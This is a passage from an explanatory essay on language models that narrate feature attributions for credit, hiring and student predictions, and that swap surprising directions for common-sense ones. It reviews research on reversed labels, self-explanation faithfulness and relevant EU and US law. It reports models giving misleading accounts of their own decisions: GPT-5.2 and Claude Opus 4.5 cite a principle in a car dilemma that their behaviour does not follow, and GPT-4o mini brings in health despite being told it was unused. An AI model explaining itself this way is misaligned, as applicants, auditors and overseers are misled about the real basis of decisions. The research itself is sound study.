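A prior about family support is a belief about how two things are related, so experiments with reversed labels come closer to it than experiments on single facts, such as the name of a film director. A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 32 labelled examples per task, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", and then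 swapped the labels. A model that follows the swapped examples should label a favourable review "negative".

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 followed the reversed rule 77.5% of the time, as its accuracy measured against the ordinary labels fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. At its usual error rate, it would have missed the reversed label 9.7% of the time instead of 22.5%, so the subtraction used earlier for narrators gives an override rate of about 13%. Small models mostly kept to the ordinary labels, or at best did no better than guessing.

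Instruction tuning made models worse at following reversed labels. When all the labels in the prompt's examples were reversed, the largest version of Google's PaLM without instruction tuning fell to 31% accuracy against the original labels, while no instruction-tuned version fell clearly below the 50% expected from guessing. Yet the same training improved performance when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". The tuned models were better at learning a rule from examples, but relied even more on the usual meaning of familiar words. A model explaining feature attributions might similarly report the correct sign for "feature 7" but reverse it for "critical account", even if the numbers were identical.

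Further training can undo some of this. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that symbol tuning, which trains models on examples with arbitrary labels, restored much of their ability to follow reversed labels. The models had seen no reversed labels in that training and had only practised working out what labels meant from the prompt.

The problem persists in small models. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), their predictions matched the reversed labels 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, which is close to chance. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero and presents this as a paradox. But it counts a prediction as an override only if it equals both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible when every label is reversed. The results near 50% are more informative,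 because they show that the examples weakened the models' prior without getting the models to follow the new rule.

Reversed labels are a simple case of analysing data that contradict expectation, since the model has to find the pattern in the examples itself. A narrator's task is easier in that respect, because the table gives each feature's direction. But the reversed examples all contradict expectation in the same way, whereas a counterintuitive feature often appears among several expected ones, so nothing else in the prompt suggests that common sense will be wrong about it.

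People have a comparable difficulty with logic called *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Suppose that everything that reduces stress improves exam results, and that missing classes reduces stress. It follows that missing classes improves exam results, but many people would hesitate to call the argument valid. Validity, like the direction in a table, doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is true. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lampinen and colleagues that found similar effects of content on the reasoning of language models.

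In their own experiments, they varied the wording of false claims, such as that London is the capital of France. The 16 models accepted a claim more readily when it was phrased as a reminder or cited an authority, and less readily when it was hedged or attributed to someone's brother. Larger models and instruction-tuned models mostly accepted fewer claims.

The effect of model size is puzzling. Larger models relied more on their memory in this experiment and in the one by Longpre and colleagues, but they were better at following reversed labels. The more expensive narrators in the audit, which are probably larger, also reversed far fewer signs than the small ones.

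A possible explanation is that larger models have stronger priors and are also better at working out what a task requires. Someone who says that London is the capital of France is probably mistaken, and correcting them is often the right response. Examples with reversed labels, on the other hand, show the model what the user wants. Narration is more like the reversed-label task, because the table determines which narrative is correct. If this explanation is right, the small narrators' many errors may come less from strong priors than from a poor grasp of the task.

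### Inside the language model

Imagine that a narrator has written "The lack of family support" and has to choose between "raised" and "lowered". In outline, the model proceeds as follows:

1. It represents each word, number and sign in the text so far as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers, and each layer adds something to them.
2. In each layer, *attention heads* carry information from earlier positions to the current one. Some of them may bring along the plus sign from the row on family support.
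3. *Feed-forward blocks* then process each position separately. They supply much of what the model learned in training, for instance that a lack of support tends to go with poor results.
4. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a score for every possible next word. The higher the score, the more likely the word.

The gap between two words' scores is the logarithm of the odds between them, so adding to a score multiplies the odds. Suppose the information from the table adds 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) to the score for "raised", and stored knowledge adds 2.20 (the natural logarithm of 9) to the score for "lowered". The gap is then 0.81, which gives odds of 9 to 4 for "lowered", or a probability of 69%, as in the calculation about students. The model can get this result by adding up opposing contributions, without reasoning about evidence.

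If the program always picks the most likely word, the narrator will write "lowered" every time, even though "raised" has a 31% probability. A moderate preference can therefore produce a very consistent error. This could be why GPT-4o mini reversed the effect of short work experience almost every time.

The numbers are invented, but there is evidence for both kinds of component. Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting off the head ends the conflict*, identified attention heads that mainly recall stored facts and others that mainly bring in information from the prompt. Jeripity Venkata stresses that this is a difference of degree, since a head can do some of both. *ReDeEP* (2025), which Jeripity Venkata also summarises, describes two failures in models that contradict the documents they are given. Copying heads lose the information they picked up from the document, and feed-forward blocks overwrite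 it with stored knowledge.

The two accounts place stored knowledge in different components, but they are compatible because both kinds of component add to the same total. Both also suggest that when the model gives a reversed answer, the correct information from the document may still have reached the right place and then been outweighed by stored knowledge.

Researchers have tested the role of the heads by interfering with them. According to Sun and colleagues, Jin's team switched off or altered the heads that caused a conflict, and Li and colleagues (2025), in *Taming knowledge conflicts in language models*, intervened in two steps, one for the heads that use the prompt and one for those that use memory. Such interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation between a head's activity and the answer, because researchers change the head and observe what happens.

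All of this work is about factual answers. A model can copy a director's name straight from a passage, but a narrator can't copy "raised" or "lowered" from the attribution table, because neither word appears there. It has to find the right row, read the sign, keep track of which outcome counts as positive, and then choose a verb. If it fails at any step, nothing from the table counters the stored association. This would fit the audit, where the small narrators copied most feature values correctly but often got the directions wrong.

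A reversed sign could occur because the narrator misread the table, or because it read the table correctly but its prior then overrode the sign. Researchers could test this with an open model such as Llama 3.3 70B by asking first for only the sign in the family support row, and then for the narrative. If the model gives the wrong sign, the error begins when it reads the table. If it correctly reports the plus sign but still writes that the lack of support counted against the student, they could strengthen the attention heads that carry the sign and see whether the verb in the narrative changes.

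## When a language model explains its own prediction

A bank could also skip the random forest and ask a language model directly whether an applicant will repay, and why. The model then both makes the prediction and explains it, and its explanation is called a *self-explanation*. The prompt usually contains no attribution table, so there are no attribution signs for the explanation to contradict. The model can write the whole explanation from general assumptions about borrowers, like the baseline narrator that never sees the attributions, and a reader would not notice.

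A narrator's prior about family support has no influence on a random forest's predictions. But when a language model itself predicts that a student without family support will fail, the same prior may be the reason, and an explanation that repeats it would be faithful. Because common sense can make a self-explanation right as well as wrong, an accurate one is only weak evidence that the model has access to the process that produced its prediction. Psychologists found the same problem in people about fifty years ago.

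### What observers can guess

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. People readily say why they like someone or took a job, but Nisbett and Wilson thought people work out these answers from general theories about what causes what. Their explanations are right when the real influence happens to be plausible, but if it seems implausible, they report that it had no effect.

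Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by comparing people's reports with outsiders' guesses. Students read the file of a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. The files varied in whether they described her as attractive, gave her excellent academic credentials, or mentioned that she had spilled coffee during the interview or had been in a serious car accident. Some students also expected to meet her. The students rated her on qualities such as likability, intelligence and flexibility, then reported how each fact had influenced their ratings. Nisbett and Bellows measured the real effects by comparing the groups' average ratings.

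Other people, who had not read the file, guessed how such facts would influence them. The students' reports closely matched these guesses, but neither matched the real effects for most of the ratings. Both were accurate for the intelligence ratings, presumably because everyone knows that good grades count as a sign of intelligence.

The main criticism came from Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller in 1978. According to the summary in PhilArchive, an index of philosophical work, they objected to the statistical tests and to an argument that no evidence could refute. When they reanalysed the experiment with the job applicant, they found clear evidence that the students had access to their reasons. The objection about refutation is also serious, because if a wrong report is taken to show a lack of access and a correct one only a lucky theory, no report can count as evidence of access.

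Comparing the reports with outsiders' guesses avoids this difficulty, because people who know something about their own reasons should be *more* accurate than the outsiders. For a language model, the outsider can be another language model. If a model has information about its own predictions that other models lack, its explanations should be more useful for predicting its behaviour than theirs.

### Comparing self-explanations with SHAP values

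Researchers can also compute an attribution for the language model and compare it with the model's own account. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B) the details of loans from LendingClub, a US lending platform, and asked for the probability of repayment. For 250 loans, they computed SHAP values by varying the features in the prompt and recording how the stated probability changed. In a separate prompt, they asked the models whether each feature would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all.

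"When Language Models Replace Feature Attributions with Common Sense in Explaining Predictions" compares the models' answers with the SHAP values for two features. All three models answered that a high ratio of debt to income counts against a borrower, and the SHAP values for Llama and Qwen agreed. But for Gemma, high debt ratios raised the predicted chance of repayment. The answers and the SHAP values agreed for all three models on the loan's sub-grade, a risk rating from A1 to G5.

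The SHAP values also showed that a higher interest rate lowered the predicted chance of repayment for all three language models but raised it for LightGBM, a conventional model trained on the same kind of loans. Lenders charge risky borrowers more, so the language models' result is the expected one. LightGBM was still the better predictor, with an AUC of 0.73 compared with 0.67 for Gemma, the best of the three language models. The unexpected effect of interest rate in LightGBM may come from the overlap between a loan's interest rate and its grade.

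A companion paper, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025), extended the comparison to 47 numerical features from data on Polish bankruptcies, US loans and expiring finance licences in Hong Kong. It counted a feature's direction as positive if the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral otherwise. The table shows how often the models' answers matched, averaged over the three datasets.

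| Model | Asked for the direction only | Asked for a reason as well |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Guessing among the three answers would be right about 33% of the time. Qwen and Mistral each answered "positive" for the direction of their most important bankruptcy feature, but the SHAP values showed a strong negative relationship. AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models relied on associations with the words in the feature names.

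The prompt may have caused some of the mismatches. It was about a feature's impact on the classification task, and it neither showed a case nor mentioned the model's own predictions. The answers are therefore closer to beliefs about companies than to reports of how the model reached a prediction. Also, the "positive" outcome in the bankruptcy data is going bankrupt. If a model labels high profits "positive", the label may mean "good for the company", which would agree with a SHAP value showing that high profits lower the predicted risk of bankruptcy.

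### When the SHAP values are unreliable

A mismatch can also arise because the SHAP values misrepresent the language model. Computing them involves leaving out words, which can produce fragments unlike anything the model saw in training. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) examined this in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, using Gemma 2 2B and a task about illogical statements. They replaced a few words to make an illogical statement logical, and kept only the cases where the model got both versions right. Only the replaced words differ between the two versions, so a good attribution should usually give them more weight than the rest.

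SHAP did so in only 12% of the altered cases, compared with nearly 95% for activation patching, which copies internal states from one run of the model into another and measures the effect on the answer. The comparison favours patching because it starts from the same word replacements, but 12% is still very low for a method meant to find the words that matter.

The loan data are probably less vulnerable to this problem, because the researchers replaced feature values with those of typical cases, which kept the prompt readable. Some combinations would still be unrealistic, such as an excellent grade with a very high interest rate. The researchers also used only four random orderings of the features per case to save computing time. A single correlation also cannot describe a feature whose effect changes direction, as the debt ratio's may in Gemma. Disagreement with SHAP therefore doesn't prove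 that a self-explanation is wrong.

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, instead checked a language model's explanations against evidence from outside the model. DeepSeek-R1 classified film reviews, news articles and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies, and explained each answer. Simple linear classifiers, trained on the same kind of text, identified the words that supported or contradicted a label. Patil then counted how many of the five strongest words of each kind appeared in DeepSeek's explanation.

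When DeepSeek classified news articles correctly, its explanations mentioned 53% of the supporting words and 15% of the contradicting ones. When it classified them incorrectly, its explanations mentioned 47% and 25%. The pattern was the same in the other two datasets. Patil concludes that the explanations reflect evidence in the text and are not pure invention.

That seems right, but it is also compatible with an explanation written only to justify the answer. The method section defines supporting and contradicting words relative to the *linear classifier's* label. If the classifier is right and DeepSeek is wrong, the "contradicting" words often favour DeepSeek's answer, so any justification of that answer would probably mention them. The words may also have had little effect on DeepSeek's prediction. Removing the supporting words from news articles, instead of random ones, changed only about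 7% of its predictions.

### Predicting the model's next answer

A more direct test is to change the input and see what the model does. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the questions were predictions about people, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would leave. The rest were moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. For the predictions about people, the test worked as follows:

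1. A model reads a description of a person, then gives an answer and an explanation.
2. The researchers select another person from the same dataset who differs in at most two features.
3. Five language models, the predictors, guess what the first model will answer for the second person. They guess once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the question about the second person, and the researchers compare the guesses with its answer.

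The score is the improvement in the predictors' accuracy as a share of the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, about 35% of the possible improvement. All 18 models had positive scores, from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B.

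These gains are substantial, but they come partly from a weakness of the predictors, which too often expected the second person to receive a different answer when they had no explanation. Explanations roughly halved this error for three of the five predictors. The two strongest made it less often even without explanations, and their accuracy rose by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

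A generic explanation might correct the same error, so the comparison with other models is essential. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. These are the scores for the top three models in each family:

| Model family | Own explanations | Other families' explanations | Difference in points |
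|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

Self-explanations did better in every family, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Mayne's team concludes that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from other families scored 88% to 95% as high. Most of what makes a self-explanation useful is therefore available to an outsider, as it was for Nisbett's students. Even for the GPT-5 models, where the difference was largest, self-explanations led to only about one more correct guess in a hundred.

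One of the paper's examples suggests where the difference might come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a similar employee who had more education and had been at the company longer. All five predictors guessed correctly when given the model's own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

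GPT-5.2 may have had some access to how it reached its prediction. But its advantage may instead come from a stronger general prior than Sonnet's that new employees leave, which could shape both its predictions and its explanations. The outside models were also at a disadvantage because each had explained its *own* answer, which happened to match GPT-5.2's. A model that had seen many of GPT-5.2's predictions and was asked to explain them might do better.

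### Explanations that mislead

The averages also hide explanations that give a false picture of the model. Mayne's team calls an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrongly after reading it. In their printed results for ten models, this happened in 13% to 15% of cases for the two smallest and 6% to 9% for the others. The definition includes cases where the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation, so some of these explanations may have been useless rather than harmful.

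Other explanations were plainly misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. A preference for saving women fits both choices, while the stated principle fits only the first. The average score was only 6% on the moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on the diabetes data.

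In the breast cancer data, misleading explanations were most strongly associated with changes in radiation therapy, and were about 1.8 times as likely when that feature changed. As in the pneumonia data, doctors may have treated high-risk patients more intensively, so a model could reasonably link radiation therapy to either higher or lower risk, but this is a guess.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked models to revise a description so that their own prediction would change. One task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. When Llama 3.3 70B received its revised descriptions in a new conversation, its prediction changed as intended 67% of the time. With the earlier conversation still in the prompt, the rate rose to 99%. Asking a model to confirm its explanation in the same conversation can therefore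 make the explanation look much more faithful than it is.

### Preferences that common sense can't supply

Researchers can separate self-knowledge from common sense by training a model to make decisions that common sense would not predict. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose for 100 characters, including Macbeth, who was shopping for a condo. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each of five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights.

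The researchers then estimated from new choices which weights the models were using, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The original models could not guess these weights without the training, and their reports had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with them.

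This is much better evidence of self-knowledge than a correct statement that debt counts against a borrower. The reports were still far from exact, but they improved after further training on correct reports for half of the characters. Correlations for the other half reached about 0.75. For characters whose preferences the researchers had not set, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. That result is harder to interpret because the models chose for these characters using their ordinary beliefs, which another model might also have guessed.

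In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the first part of this experiment with the open Qwen3 models. They found that a model can learn to make the right choices long before it can report the weights behind them. Early in the 32-billion-parameter model's training, the weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the target weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it was using. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never been trained to report its weights.

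Smaller versions learned the choices almost as well but did not learn to give accurate reports, and two of them tended to report the opposite of what they did. Before any training on the random weights, all but the smallest version had reported their preferences better than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the reports at that stage.

The researchers also found that the learned preferences sat about five or six layers earlier in the accurate version of the model than in the inaccurate one. They hypothesize that the parts of the model that put information into words can use the preferences only if they are available early enough. Consistent with this, a 14-billion-parameter version reported its preferences much better when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

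In another test, researchers made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported their preferences. They measured how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two patterns were more alike in the more accurate reporters, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the less accurate ones. This suggests that accurate reports partly draw on the same information as the choices. Comparing the patterns also offers a way to check a self-explanation without already knowing the right answer. So far the method has worked in one narrow setting, with preferences the researchers had given the models.

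Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, show that such tests can easily go wrong when the answer can be predicted from the input alone. In an earlier experiment by another team, language models learned from examples to predict how strongly their internal states favoured a memorised fact over a contradictory statement in the prompt. Simple classifiers given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did as well as the models or better, so the models' success need not reflect knowledge of their own internal states. For one set of labels, a classifier was right 57% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemma 3 27B.

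Singh and colleagues accept that the random weights in Macbeth's condo choices rule out this kind of shortcut. But they point out that the model may have stored a fact about its preferences during training, without observing itself as it decides. Plunkett and colleagues also leave this possibility open. Stored knowledge, if accurate, would be enough for someone who only wants to know why a model preferred one condo to another.

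The same experiment could show whether priors distort self-explanations as they distort narratives about other models. Where common sense clearly favors one direction, about half of the random weights should go against it, for example by favoring low ceilings. If the models report these weights less accurately than the others, and their errors lean toward the usual preference, then their expectations are distorting their reports.

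## What overrides cost applicants, auditors and institutions

The person an explanation concerns usually has no attribution table to compare it with, whether a narrator or the predicting model wrote it. A refused borrower has only the letter to go on when deciding whether to appeal and what to change before applying again. Staff who handle complaints may also read the letters without opening the tables. An override can mislead all of these readers, and they have little reason to check it because it agrees with what they already believe.

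### Advice that points the wrong way

In their audit of refusals, Van den Bulck and colleagues also asked the narrators to tell each person what to do next. In one published narrative, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tells a German borrower that the requested 48-month repayment period counted most against the application, and suggests asking for closer to 18 months, the average among approved applicants. Asking for a shorter period is the right direction, so the advice is at least a reasonable start.

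When the direction is reversed, the same instruction produces bad advice. GPT-4o mini got the direction wrong for almost every employee with one to five years of work experience, whose short experience had counted in their favour. Suppose an invented employee has four years' experience and a 44% predicted chance of leaving, and their company denies promotion from 40% upwards. With seven years' experience, the prediction model would give them 52%. If the employee reads that a lack of experience was the problem, they may wait three years and get a worse result, with whatever raised their score still unaddressed.

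The attribution table alone doesn't prove that more experience would raise the score. Someone would have to rerun the model with seven years of experience to find out. But a favourable attribution is a good reason to change another feature first.

A wrong label can make the advice absurd. In the old release of the German Credit data, customers labeled "no checking account" did have one. A narrator that treats this value as a weakness might well advise them to open an account.

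Applicants can challenge some errors more easily than others. A student who has never failed a class knows that "you've faced challenges in the past" is false, but the employee with four years' experience knows that the figure is correct and can't tell how the model used it. People are therefore probably least likely to contest the reversals that best fit common sense.

Van den Bulck and colleagues did not study how applicants understand or act on the narratives, so the harm is an inference from the texts. It also depends on the kind of error. Most reversals in the audit presented a favourable feature as a reason for refusal, which gives the applicant a false problem to work on. Much more rarely, they presented an unfavourable feature as a strength, which hides a real problem.

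### Who gets the wrong explanation

GPT-4o mini's mistake about experience affected some groups of Saudi employees much more than others, because those groups were more likely to have one to five years of experience.

| Employees | Had 1–5 years' experience | Direction of their most important feature correct |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53% | 37% |
| Men | 26% | 70% |
| Aged 21–30 | 69% | 34% |
| Aged 31 and over | 16% | 67% |

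Differences in experience could explain most of the gap between women and men. If experience was the most important feature for everyone in the one-to-five-year band, and the narrator always reversed its direction, that alone would give 53% of women and 26% of men a wrong direction. The difference is 27 points, compared with an observed gap of about 34.

The researchers changed the age stated in the prompt, and nothing else in the profile, to test whether the narrator was reacting to the group itself. When they relabelled young employees as older, accuracy for the most important feature hardly changed (34% before, 32% after). Swapping an employee's sex had no significant effect on the accuracy of the directions. The narrator made the same mistake about anyone with short experience, and those people were more often young or female.

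Hiding protected attributes such as age, sex and health from the narrator doesn't solve the problem, because gaps between groups still appeared in the student data. Ministral 14B got 75% of the directions right for students in good health and 56% for those in poor health, while Mistral Large got 92% and 83%. The students in poor health more often had three favourable top features, which these narrators tended to describe as risks.

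In the Saudi data, hiding the attributes had mixed effects. Ministral's sign accuracy for employees under 31 rose from 69% to 81%, but GPT-4o mini's accuracy in stating women's feature values fell from 96% to 84%.

None of the 19 significant gaps in faithfulness involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, which made too few mistakes for large gaps to appear. With only 100 people per dataset, the audit could have missed small gaps. Van den Bulck and colleagues worry that institutions with less money will give their applicants less faithful explanations, but at the prices they list, a 250-word narrative from Sonnet costs less than a cent, even with a prompt of 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Privacy seems a better reason than cost to choose a small model, since a bank can run Ministral on its own computers without sending applicants' data to another company.

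A model that explains predictions faithfully can still treat groups differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law school applicants and 12% of white ones that race and gender had played no role in the decision. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the rate for them fell to 10%. These disclaimers took up space in a short text. The narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 15% of the features outside the top three, compared with 28% when the prompt left out race.

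GPT-4o mini also introduced factors that the predictive model had not used. It mentioned health in 28% of the narratives for students in poor health and in 2% of the others. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as affecting the outcome, although GPT-4o mini was told in the prompt that the predictive model had not used it. Checking whether a narrative reverses the sign of an attribution would miss this, because a feature outside the model has no attribution.

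### A flawed model that reads as a sensible one

A surprising direction is often the first sign of a problem in a model or its data. Researchers found one such problem when they noticed that asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia. An override removes that warning and can make the model more dangerous to use. A doctor who read that asthma had *raised* a patient's predicted risk would assume that the low score already accounted for the asthma, and would have more reason to send the patient home.

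The Saudi data show how little an auditor might learn from narratives alone. GPT-4o mini reported the favourable effect of short experience correctly for only two of 39 employees. An auditor who read ten of these narratives at random would have a 55% chance of seeing neither of the two:

$$\frac{29 \times 28}{39 \times 38} \approx 0.55$$

Even an auditor who did see one might think it was the mistake, because the other nine or so agree with one another and with common sense. The favourable effect of short experience may be a real pattern or a quirk of the survey, but these texts would give nobody a reason to investigate it. The company would keep using the model, and its staff would have read a series of sensible reasons to trust it.

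Auditors can check for overrides by reading the tables, which in this case showed the favourable direction every time. A complaints officer or lawyer who has only the applicant's letter can't make that check.

### Whether narratives help anyone judge a prediction

Narratives can hide problems even when they follow the table. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether well-written narratives help a reader work with a model's predictions. The model forecast a French household's weekly electricity use from consumption in earlier weeks, the time of year and public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote narratives about 60 forecasts, based on the forecasts' SHAP values.

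The same two language models also served as the readers, so the experiments involved no people. In each task, these judges saw the data and the forecast, with or without a narrative, and rated their own confidence. In most comparisons they also saw the SHAP values and the forecasting model's usual error. The table shows how often they answered correctly.

| Task | Without narrative | With narrative |
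|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when the inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a forecast from ordinary data as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

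Only the last difference is statistically clear. For that task, the researchers altered the past consumption figures to look too low in the cold season and too high in the warm season, then reran the forecasting model and had the narrators explain the new results. The narrators described the misleading attributions as if they made sense, and the judges recognised only half as many unreliable forecasts as they did without a narrative. The judges also called ordinary forecasts reliable slightly more often, so the narratives seem to have made them more trusting in general.

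Lukassen and colleagues had expected a language model to notice that the consumption figures didn't fit the season. If the narrator had mentioned this, the judges would have had the warning they needed. So the strong general knowledge that leads to overrides doesn't guarantee that a narrator will point out an anomaly.

The results on confidence are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence whatever it contains. In their second experiment, average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with one written about a different week, but the increase with the wrong narrative narrowly missed statistical significance. In the first experiment, adding a narrative to the full set of numbers had no significant effect on confidence.

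The lack of improvement on the other tasks is also hard to apply to people. A language model can read a SHAP table directly, so a narrative that repeats the table gives it little new information. Lay readers gain much more. In a study by Martens and colleagues, respondents understood a credit decision far better from a narrative than from a SHAP plot. That test measured whether people understood the explanation, not whether they noticed when the model was wrong. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations made people accept more of an AI system's incorrect recommendations, but those explanations weren't narratives.

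### How people react to a surprising direction

A faithful narrative has a drawback too, because it sometimes includes claims that readers find hard to believe. Qu and colleagues tested how people deal with counterintuitive features in a study of product reviews. They showed each of 300 people recruited online four words that strongly predicted a good or bad review, but not in an obvious way. The participants judged which kind of review each word predicted, described situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and decided whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The correct answer to the last question was always yes, because removing any of these words made the classifier significantly worse.

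One group of 50 had no help. The other five groups saw different kinds of evidence from the training data:

- a pie chart with the shares of positive and negative reviews containing the word
- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing it
- common phrases containing it, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes" for the word "minutes"
- the pie chart together with the reviews
- the pie chart together with the phrases

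Without help, people chose the right direction 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Only 25% of their answers both had the right direction and accepted the word as strong evidence. Readers of a letter are in a similar position if the narrator reverses a surprising direction, since they won't sense that anything is wrong.

The pie chart helped more people quickly judge the direction correctly, but they didn't find the system more understandable or trustworthy, and they were no better at explaining why the word predicted what it did. Reading the example reviews took longer and did not significantly improve judgements of direction. People did best when they had the pie chart with either the reviews or the phrases. They made more correct judgements and rated the system as more helpful and trustworthy.

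This suggests that when a narrator states a surprising direction correctly, readers may accept it without understanding it. Evidence from the data would help, provided it is real. Qu and colleagues also describe an experiment by another team in which people saw randomly highlighted words and made up reasons why those words mattered. Readers may likewise supply a false reason for a surprising direction if the narrative gives none.

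### What the law requires

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output and that have legal or similarly serious effects. It entitles the person affected to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It does not mention accuracy or whether each feature counted for or against the person. But a letter that presents a favourable feature as a main reason for refusal gets one of the main elements wrong, so its explanation hardly seems meaningful.

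It is less clear whether anyone can use this right yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems in areas such as credit and employment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not postpone it, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the postponed rules include the ones that determine which systems count as high-risk, so the right probably covers no systems until those rules apply.

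Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, takes the same view of another duty in that chapter. It expects the duty to report serious incidents to apply to these systems from December 2027. A court could still read Article 86 differently.

Many existing systems may also remain exempt after that date. Under the amended act, the high-risk rules apply to a system already in use before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that keeps its old scoring model might therefore not have to explain its decisions under Article 86 for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

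European data protection law already gives people a similar right where a decision is fully automated. The EU Court of Justice interpreted it in February 2025 in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Telling her how much the result would have changed with different personal data might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not.

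An override fails this standard because it describes a principle that the model did not apply. The court's suggestion about different data would also expose many reversals. If a company had to tell the employee with four years' experience what score seven years would have produced, it could hardly keep giving the false advice. A company that withholds details as trade secrets must give them to the data protection authority or the court, which decides what the person may see. Someone outside the company could then compare the letter with the table.

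In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons when they refuse credit. Its official commentary, as of 2025, requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. It requires lenders to disclose a factor even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, and gives the age of a car as an example. This comes close to a direct rule against replacing a surprising reason with a plausible one.

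The same commentary doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so they can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. A plain list offers fewer chances than a narrative to get a factor's direction backwards, but it can still contain the wrong factors. If it includes a feature that counted in the applicant's favour, the applicant is given a false reason for the refusal.

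Choosing features by the absolute size of their attributions makes this more likely. For a third of the students in the audit, the top three features were all favourable, so the list contained no reason for the adverse decision. A lender in that position would have to look further down the table for the features that counted against the applicant.

A wrong explanation can also prevent people from using their other rights. The Sozialministerium (2025), Austria's social affairs ministry, points out in a manual for businesses that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. Someone who challenges a refusal on the basis of an override will dispute a reason that played no part in the decision.

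### The case for overriding

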